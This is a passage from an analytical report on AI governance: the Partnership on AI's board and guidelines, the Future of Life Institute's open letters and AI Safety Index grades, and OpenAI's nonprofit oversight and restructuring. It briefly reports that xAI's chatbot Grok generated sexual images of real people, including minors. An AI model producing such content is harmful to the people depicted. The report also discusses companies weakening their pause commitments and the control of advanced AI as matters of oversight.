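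Six directors from outside the technology companies joined the board at the same time as Apple. They included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei counted as a director from outside the companies because OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit.

### What the companies control

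The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. If each group votes together, neither can outvote the other. Every member company makes an annual charitable contribution. The partnership treats the companies' main contributions as general support, so a company cannot tie that money to a particular project. The directors approve the overall strategy and research framework, but not the findings or recommendations of individual projects.

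If the staff are drafting advice on how much companies should pay the people who label training data, a director from a company that buys a lot of labelling has no right to remove a recommended minimum wage. The company also cannot withdraw its money from the project, because none of its money is earmarked for it. These protections are useful, and stronger than those at many industry bodies.

However, the same director helped to approve the research framework, and could have argued a year earlier for a different subject. The board also approves every new member and, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, sets the chief executive's pay. Under the rules, companies cannot edit the findings, but they have half the votes on what the staff will study. Companies have also supplied the chair. Horvitz held the post from 2017 to 2023,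 and Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, held it by 2025.

A company that dislikes the Partnership's direction can also leave. The search company Baidu joined in 2018 as the only Chinese member and left in 2020, blaming high membership fees and its own financial troubles. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* cites an estimate by *Wired* that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so the fee can hardly have been decisive, and experts thought tension between the United States and China was a more likely reason. Concordia AI, a safety organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore, has since joined, but the 2025 list contains no large Chinese developer.

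The partnership could survive one such departure fairly easily. If a company paid $300,000, its exit would have cost the partnership about 4 per cent of the $7.7 million it received in 2020, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. Losing most of the companies would be harder to survive, since they provided 53 per cent of revenue in 2025. The partnership also spent more than it received every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million before a small surplus in 2024. These finances give it some reason not to annoy its donors, though there is no direct evidence that money changed any of its findings.

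Outsiders can't see how the Partnership on AI reaches its conclusions. VentureBeat noted that the partnership publishes its members' names but rarely discloses which of them contributed to a policy paper. Without the drafts or the comments, they can't compare what the companies asked for with what the staff wrote. This lack of disclosure seems a more serious problem than anything in the make-up of the board.

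### One guideline, from working group to use

Synthetic media are images, audio and video that AI has made or altered. The partnership began work on them in May 2019, when people were starting to worry about political deepfakes and faked intimate images of women. It set up a steering committee that year and worked with the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS on a contest to build software to detect deepfakes. In 2020 it published 12 principles for labelling manipulated media.

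The Partnership on AI published the full guideline, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, on 27 February 2023, after collecting comments from more than 100 stakeholders. Its first ten backers were Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok, the dating company Bumble, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, WITNESS and the start-ups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023, and Google later, according to the partnership's *PAI announces Google to join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*.

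WITNESS had its own reason to take part. Its *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) explains that the lives of people who film abuses in conflict zones may depend on others believing their footage. If viewers come to doubt all video, real evidence will persuade fewer people.

The framework has separate advice for those who build AI tools, those who create media with them and those who distribute the results. For a realistic AI-made video of a politician, the company that built the tool can embed a hidden marker in the file (a form of indirect disclosure), and the person who made the video can add a visible label (direct disclosure). A social media platform can read the hidden marker and display a label of its own, but this only works if the tool added the marker and the platform looks for it. No single company can solve the problem alone, and the need for somewhere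 to agree on a method is probably the best argument for a body like the partnership.

Supporters agree to provide an example each year of how they have applied the framework. The Partnership on AI says on the framework's website that it does not audit or certify them. The case studies came out in March 2024, November 2024 and 2025. By the final round, 18 supporters had submitted one, according to the Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*.

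Adobe's case is among the more concrete. The company built both direct and indirect disclosure into Firefly, its image generator, and credits the framework with guidance on how to do so, according to Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*. The advice was to "take steps to provide disclosure mechanisms" for people who make and share synthetic media, wording loose enough that a much weaker system than Adobe's could satisfy it. Adobe already led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes this kind of labelling, so it may well have done the same without the framework.

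Several of the other case studies do not describe a supporter applying the framework to its own products. Code for Africa analysed an opposition party's election advert whose treatment of a flag had caused controversy. It argued that a label from the video's creator could have reduced the harm and kept attention on the party's message. Meedan, a technology nonprofit, described an investigation in South Asia into harmful synthetic media, including whether closed messaging apps are useful places to find it. Both appear in Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. They are good arguments for labelling, but they cannot show that the framework changed anyone's conduct.

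The supporters wrote these accounts themselves, and a company is unlikely to submit one in which it ignored the advice. There is also no comparison with similar companies that never signed up. The partnership acknowledges that its evidence is a "limited sample" in its 2025 analysis of the cases, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*.

### Documentation, incidents and data work

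ABOUT ML is the partnership's guidance on documenting machine learning systems so that a buyer or reviewer can find out, for example, what data the makers used and what they designed the system to do. The partnership published the main reference document in 2021. The following year it ran three pilots, with the United Nations' humanitarian office, the financial software company Intuit and a smaller firm, Biologit. None of the three is a leading AI developer, so the pilots provide little evidence of whether the guidance is usable at the companies whose documentation matters most.

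The AI Incident Database, which the partnership launched in 2020, is a public collection of more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic program can search it for failures of similar products. Anyone can read the database, including journalists and researchers who criticise the partnership's corporate members, so it is useful whether or not those members behave well.

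The guidance on data work, also from 2021, concerns the people who label and clean training data, often for low pay and several steps removed from the company that uses their work. The Partnership on AI says Google DeepMind adopted these recommendations in 2022. If so, this is a stronger result than most of the others, because it involves a leading developer and a practice that costs money.

### Access Now resigns

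Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it said it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It had joined hoping to influence how companies behaved, but found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society", even though nonprofit, civic and human rights groups made up more than half of the members by then.

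Access Now also had a separate complaint about consensus. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, but the members disagreed too much for the partnership to produce anything close to this position. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns to ban it.

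More time might have improved the companies' attitudes. Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, argued this to VentureBeat, noting that its programmes were only two years old. But more time would not make Amazon agree to ban its own product. A body that works by consensus can probably settle how to do something its members already accept, such as labelling synthetic images. It is badly suited to deciding whether companies should sell a product at all, so a group that mainly wants prohibitions has little reason to stay.

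The partnership sometimes opposes a technology. It had already opposed algorithms that assess defendants before trial when, in 2020, it argued that the US Bureau of Prisons should not use a risk score called PATTERN to choose prisoners for early release during the pandemic. On facial recognition it published an educational resource but took no position. Lyons said it decided case by case, according to where it could have the most effect. That may be true, but two of its founders sell facial recognition, which makes the technology harder for the partnership to criticise than a prison service's risk score.

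Lyons's evidence that companies had changed was thin. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the deepfake detection contest, but this required little of firms with large research departments. She also said that the partnership's work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the issue internally, but declined to name the companies. Amazon and Microsoft had announced temporary halts to selling facial recognition to US police that June, during the largest protests in the country's history. The timing suggests that the protests influenced those decisions more than the partnership did.

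Access Now thanked the partnership for a "good learning experience" and said it would put its effort where it expected more results. It stopped short of accusing anyone of ethics washing, which means using ethical language to look responsible without changing conduct.

### Which claims can outsiders check?

The partnership's list of achievements has grown since 2020, and some of them are easy to verify. Anyone can open the AI Incident Database, or make an image with Firefly and inspect the file for a marker. Meta cited the partnership's guidance on publishing AI research when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. The citation is public, but it does not show whether the guidance changed how Meta released the model.

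The claim that DeepMind adopted the data work recommendations is harder to check. An outsider would need contracts, pay records or testimony from the workers, who may be employed by a contractor in another country and may not know whose model they are helping to train. The claim could be accurate, but the public has to take it largely on trust.

The partnership also says that conversations between its members in 2019 inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that develops a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from. This could be the partnership's most important effect, since a shared standard can outlast any guideline. The claim is plausible, but nobody can test it properly, because the same engineers might have met somewhere else. What Lyons said about unnamed companies cannot be checked at all.

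Outsiders can usually verify what the partnership produced, and sometimes that a company used it, but they can rarely tell whether the company acted differently as a result. Access Now's complaint about attitudes is therefore neither proved nor refuted, although the partnership's access to the companies put it in a much better position to collect the evidence.

### The tenth anniversary

By July 2026 the partnership had more than 150 members in over 20 countries, according to Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). In its anniversary year it adopted a strategy for 2027 to 2031 that centres on trust among the organisations that build, supply and use AI, with particular attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. In October it started a programme on AI and psychological well-being and admitted eight new members in that field (Partnership on AI, 2026). These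 subjects differ from those of the fairness and safety groups it set up in 2018, but they fit the way people now use chatbots.

On 6 July, during the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they are doing about responsible AI. It also announced an annual report on the results, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. Members get the hub first, and the public should have access in spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, said that the field has principles but lacks "proof", by which she meant a verified, shared baseline of good practice.

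Finlay was speaking about the whole field, but her remark applies to the partnership too. It spent about $52 million between 2017 and 2024, much of it on developing and promoting good practice. If that work had produced a verified baseline, there would be no need to start building one in 2026. The announcement is a concession that citations, pilots and supporters' case studies were not enough to show that the earlier guidelines had worked, though it doesn't show that they failed.

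Through the hub, the partnership will ask organisations for their actions, progress and outcomes. For synthetic media, an action might be a new labelling policy, progress might be the share of generated images that carry a label, and an outcome might be that fewer people mistake fakes for real footage. The partnership's existing evidence is mostly about actions. Outcomes are far harder to measure, and companies have little incentive to publish bad ones.

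The annual report is supposed to deal with this by assessing whether the recorded actions produce real results. A working group of members and outsiders will guide its methods and editorial direction. The partnership calls the report independent, but it will also run the hub that supplies the data, and some of the organisations being assessed may have ties to the working group. In 2023 AI Now distinguished between in-house, hired and independent auditors, and this arrangement looks closer to in-house than the word "independent" suggests.

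Early contributors to the hub include BBC StoryWorks, which had made a video series with the partnership, and New America, which provided a series on AI for middle powers. Neither organisation develops large AI models. A platform's figures on how many AI-made videos lost their labels before anyone saw them, for example, would be more informative.

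## What does the Future of Life Institute do?

The Future of Life Institute is a US nonprofit that tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, chiefly AI but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It funds research, organises open letters, lobbies governments and grades AI companies on safety. Unlike the Partnership on AI, it has no company members and takes no money from AI developers, so it can publish criticism they dislike. However, it sees much less of their internal work than the Partnership does.

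### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

According to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, the institute's founders were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They launched it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014.

In January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers from companies and universities to Puerto Rico to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. One signatory recalled on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) that an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, circulated there. The letter mainly called for more research by AI researchers, which made it easy for them to sign.

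Elon Musk provided the seed money for what the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls the first academic grant programme in AI safety. The programme allocated $7 million in 2015, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. This was a large sum for a subject that few universities were willing to support at the time.

A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced the Asilomar AI Principles. The 23 principles cover research, ethics and longer-term risks. One holds that advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should plan for it with corresponding care. California's legislature endorsed the principles unanimously in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, which calls them one of the earliest and most influential sets of their kind. They were certainly early, but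 their influence is harder to see, since the endorsement placed no obligation on any company and AI Now's 2017 complaint that nobody enforced ethics codes applies to them too. The institute later quoted the principle on advanced AI to argue that AI companies were failing to live up to it.

### The money

Until 2021 the institute was very small. In 2020 it received $482,000, spent $469,000 and paid its officers nothing, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave it only $100,000 to $250,000 a year.

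In 2021 contributions to the institute jumped to $670.5 million. Nearly all of this came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *AI apocalypse* (Bordelon, 2024) put his gift at about $660 million. Buterin gave cryptocurrency, and the institute recorded losses on sales of assets of $124 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022, so the usable sum was probably closer to $450 million.

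Most of the money soon left the institute's accounts. Its net assets fell from $537 million at the end of 2021 to less than $12 million a year later. The institute used some of it, $162.6 million, to set up a grantmaking body called the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* lists assets of $147.7 million in the foundation's 2022 filing, so the transfer must have been earlier.

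Lightcone now returns some of the money each year. In 2025 it gave the institute $45.2 million, more than 99 per cent of the institute's revenue, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. In effect, Lightcone is a related organisation that holds an endowment for the institute. Aguirre, the institute's executive director, also sits on Lightcone's board.

The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, nearly as much as the Partnership on AI spent between 2017 and 2024. It gave $26.7 million in grants to other charities and spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, slightly more than it spent on its own staff. It refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and anyone trying to build human-level general AI, a rule that now excludes Musk's company.

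This makes the Future of Life Institute unusually independent. Buterin has no role in its decisions, and no company can threaten to withdraw funding. But this independence also removes a check, because the institute could lose the confidence of most of the field and carry on for years, which the Partnership on AI could not. The institute answers for its positions mainly to a board of five directors, one of whom, Tallinn, has also been a donor.

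### How it uses open letters

Open letters let the institute, a small organisation, draw on the reputations of well-known scientists and public figures. It writes a short text, collects their signatures, and uses the attention to press for policies. Most readers can't judge whether advanced AI is dangerous, but they can see that prominent researchers think so. The institute had used the method on other subjects, gathering 3,700 scientists in 100 countries in support of the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 and more than 5,000 signatures for a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. The method's weakness is that signing a letter requires little commitment.

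The best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came out in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Stein-Perlman, 2023). If the labs would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI developer Stability AI (Kahn, 2023). The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

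The letter clearly stated how long the pause should last, but its threshold was vague. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so a rival could not know exactly which systems the pause covered, and outsiders had no way to check what anyone was training.

No leading lab announced a pause. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter did get a great deal of attention, some of it hostile, including criticism from ethics researchers who thought it distracted people from harms that were already happening.

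By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. These offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on the same verifiable terms. The letter may have made it easier for executives to say this, but by then they had more immediate reasons, such as Anthropic's Mythos model finding thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

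In October 2025 the institute published a shorter and more radical statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon joined them, making the signatories a more unusual mix than before.

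The statement doesn't specify who would decide when the ban could end, whereas a six-month pause ends on a set date. The institute itself criticises the companies' offers to pause for a similar omission, since they don't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. No government has imposed such a ban.

### How the AI Safety Index works

Since late 2024 the institute has also published the AI Safety Index, which grades leading developers. The fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies. Staff chose them mainly from a public ranking of model performance on 11 April 2026, and made sure to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

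The institute then selected 37 indicators, each a question about a company's practice or record, in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Best grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Does the company test for dangerous capabilities? | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | How does it respond to serious incidents? | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Do measurable thresholds trigger action? | B- |
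| Existential Safety | 4 | Is there a credible plan for controlling advanced AI? | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Can staff safely report concerns? | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Does it publish how its models should behave? | B+ |

For each indicator, the staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters developers seldom disclose, such as how they use new models internally before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

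Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies, so in principle all nine could have got an A. The experts were free to decide how much weight to give each indicator. One might care most about a company's written policy on whistleblowers, while another might look mainly at whether the company had punished a whistleblower.

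An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point. If three reviewers give a company's existential safety a C, a D and an F, the domain score is their average, 1.0, or a D. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally however many indicators it has.

### The Summer 2026 grades

No company did better than a C+. Z.ai's row starts with the grade it received in 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

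| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | 0.33 |

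The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 counts as a C. A difference of 0.02 is too small to mean anything when seven people are using their own judgement.

Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies got an F. The index's summary mentions a ceiling of C-, but its table shows no existential safety grade above D+. The panel thought that even the top three lacked an explicit strategy and had earned their grades mainly by publishing research and supporting outside researchers.

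The institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well volunteers perform a dangerous task with and without access to the model. It is probably the most direct way to find out whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. A year earlier the institute had praised Anthropic for running the only such trial. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use of the model, so any danger during that period remains largely unexamined.

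### Four companies weaken their promises to pause

The most important finding of the 2026 index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their safety framework commitments. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All four companies had made some commitment to pause if a system came too close to a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals, and Google DeepMind has in effect voided the commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

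Suppose a company discovers that its new model could help an amateur release a dangerous virus, and its safeguards aren't ready. The older kind of promise requires the company to stop until they are, while the newer kind lets it carry on if a rival is about to release something similar. If the rival has the same rule, each can use the other as its reason to carry on, and neither stops.

A careful developer that pauses alone may, as the companies argue, hand the lead to a careless one without preventing the danger. But this problem already existed when they made their original promises, which were valuable because they did not depend on anyone else. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

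Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with this finding rather than the grades. That seems the right order, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework without trusting the panel.

### Why the editions are hard to compare

Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.64 in Summer 2025 to 2.66 a year later, but its grade for governance fell from an A- to a B and its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C to a B-.

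Some of this movement comes from changes to the index and its reviewers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used 33 indicators for seven companies. Since then the institute has dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added indicators on serious incidents and military use. It has also moved companies' lobbying from governance to information sharing, so a company that has a good safety record but lobbies against safety regulation could improve in governance and decline in information sharing without changing its behaviour. Only four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served in Summer 2025, and one slightly harsher new reviewer could easily move a grade by a third of a point.

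xAI's fall from 1.23 to 0.65 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Its chatbot, Grok, reportedly generated sexual images of real people, including minors, which counted heavily against it. But the company also failed to answer the survey for the first time. The incidents would justify a lower grade under any sensible method, though the exact size of the drop means little.

### How far can the grades be trusted?

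The institute chooses the indicators, collects the evidence and picks the panel. It says it selected reviewers without conflicts of interest, but several share its outlook. Russell signed the pause letter, David Krueger initiated another well-known statement on extinction risk, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that published an open letter with the institute in 2023. A panel of AI ethics researchers would probably have paid more attention to discrimination and working conditions, neither of which has its own indicator.

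Two indicators are especially awkward because they give companies credit for cooperating with the institute, by answering its survey and endorsing its superintelligence statement. The effect on the overall grade is small, however. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and going from an F to an A on both indicators would add about 0.13 to that score. That could raise OpenAI's C to a C+, but it could not change the order of the top three companies.

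A shared outlook among reviewers also affects the grades more than the ranking. A panel that thinks nobody has a credible plan for controlling advanced AI will mark every company down, so the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek is more informative than Anthropic's low grade of C+.

The bigger problem for the index is limited disclosure by companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information, must assume that official reports are truthful, and often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just hasn't disclosed good ones. The index does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough to judge.

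This worry already seems to apply to the safety framework grades. Between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026, Anthropic rose from a C to a B-, OpenAI from a C to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C and Meta from a D+ to a C-. The index criticises the same four companies for weakening their promises to pause. Their frameworks did become longer and more detailed as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and the new reviewers may have been more generous. Even so, all four grades rose while the central promise got weaker, so the method probably gives documents too much credit.

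The index takes some account of companies' conduct. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone criticising it. The indicators on incidents and military work should also help the index assess conduct.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release open models, because the businesses that use such models add their own safety controls. This objection has some merit, since several indicators assume that the developer stays in control of its product. But Mistral has not published a safety framework and did not return the survey, both of which a developer of open models can do.

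The grades' influence on companies is uncertain. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was affecting internal discussions, a claim outsiders can't check. In 2025 the institute advised Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done, and by 2026 Anthropic had published one. But California had passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers in the meantime, so the index was at most one of the reasons.

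### American politics and international agreements in 2026

The Future of Life Institute now puts more effort into legislation, which fits its finding that companies can rewrite their own promises. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Tegmark responded in an institute statement that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to put the limits into law. The institute also lobbied on the European Union's AI Act, and in March 2026 it announced a cross-party Pro-Human Declaration.

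After the US midterm elections in November, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy said that "the pro-human movement is winning". Kleinman (2026) argued in *Statement* that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had chosen candidates who promised to regulate AI and punished others who took Silicon Valley's money. AI Now rarely shares the institute's view of the risks, but it interpreted the results similarly, and both organisations had good reason to want this interpretation to be true. The institute's statement also described it as the world's oldest AI think tank, although MIRI is fourteen years older.

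The institute wants binding international agreements. In September 2026, several leaders at the United Nations called for countries to rein in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words but asked for practical solutions. Four days later, Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of the most advanced models. He wanted immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. This request is narrower than a ban on superintelligence and could be easier to negotiate, but inspectors would need access to work that companies now do in private.

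The same month, the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to use a review conference in November to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The institute had been campaigning on the subject for at least nine years. Its 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, about small drones that hunt people, drew tens of millions of viewers and was screened at the UN in Geneva.

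## What happened to OpenAI's founding safety mission?

Elon Musk paid for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants in 2015. That December he helped to found OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco whose founders had similar worries about AI but decided to build it themselves. OpenAI is now one of the world's largest AI companies. A nonprofit still formally controls it, and its stated mission has changed little. But nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board, so most of the people who should be checking the company's decisions also made them.

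### A laboratory without shareholders

The founders expected somebody to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They thought these systems would be safer if controlled by people who did not need to make money from them. At first, the nonprofit's board made all final decisions. It had no investors, and donors could stop giving but had no vote.

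In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if another project with compatible values and enough concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The same board remained in charge and would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two nonprofits, found that the promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but saw little public sign of how the company regarded it. One might expect some planning by now, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

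### The capped-profit company

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit.

An early investment of $10 million in OpenAI could return at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became extremely successful, but that was the case the founders worried about, in which one company owns AGI and collects a large part of the world's income. OpenAI did not publish the terms for later investors, and Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that the size of the cap was not transparent.

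The nonprofit's board controlled the new company and could dismiss its chief executive. Investors had no say in choosing the board. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, these rules were a very strong safeguard. Microsoft had become the main investor, putting in $13 billion from 2019 onwards, according to PYMNTS's *Humanity-First Corporate Structures Highlight AI’s Growing Mind-Body Problem*.

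### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors removed Altman, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave few details, and the interim chief executive soon said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Fan and Nguyen, in a law article on AI start-ups, trace the friction on the board to the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company, which OpenAI had justified on safety grounds. Their explanation seems fair, but it does not mean that the board dismissed Altman over safety.

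The episode is much better evidence of who could overrule the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them held stakes that would lose value if the company collapsed. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on the board, but without them the board would have had little left to govern. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and he regained his seat the following March.

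*Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" when they weakened shareholders. While such a company is private, groups other than shareholders may pose the larger threat to its mission. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where denying investors a vote offered no protection against staff who were ready to resign together.

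### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company in return for shares, and spend the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. In a May 2025 letter quoted by Lawfare, Altman admitted that in 2015 the founders "did not have a detailed sense" of how they would achieve their mission.

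The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to the plan because they supervise charities. In April 2025 they received a public letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking them to block it. Its signatories included at least three Nobel laureates, according to Weiss (2026) in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October it completed a different restructuring. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent.

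The profit cap disappeared, so the early investor in the example above would now keep the whole $3 billion, and the foundation would gain only if its own shares rose in value. Those shares were worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and Not For Private Gain accepts that they let the foundation start spending sooner. But the public lost its claim on most of the profits in the extreme case OpenAI had designed the cap for.

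The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and must approve any change to the mission in writing. In decisions about safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The foundation can still legally overrule the chief executive, the investors and the company's board.

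In September 2026 every foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the foundation reversed a decision by the company, nearly all its directors would be overruling themselves. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the foundation. The two directors it had appointed to both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

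Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. The committee clearly has some power, but OpenAI has not disclosed when or why it used that power. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff.

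Not For Private Gain assessed each of the 20 main provisions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and potentially noncompliant on three, including the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. On eight others it could only presume compliance, because nothing public suggested a breach. The lawyers are not neutral, since they opposed the restructuring and OpenAI had subpoenaed one of them. Still, they credit OpenAI in several places, and OpenAI is responsible for the large number of presumptions because it could publish the relevant contracts.

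### Musk's lawsuit and the foundation's money

Kolter was testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, who left the board in 2018 and now owns a rival company, argued that they had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the new structure in place. The trial's main benefit to outsiders was probably the testimony, which revealed more about the safety committee than OpenAI had.

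Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves out the nonprofit's most important remaining power, which is to stop the company from doing something unsafe.

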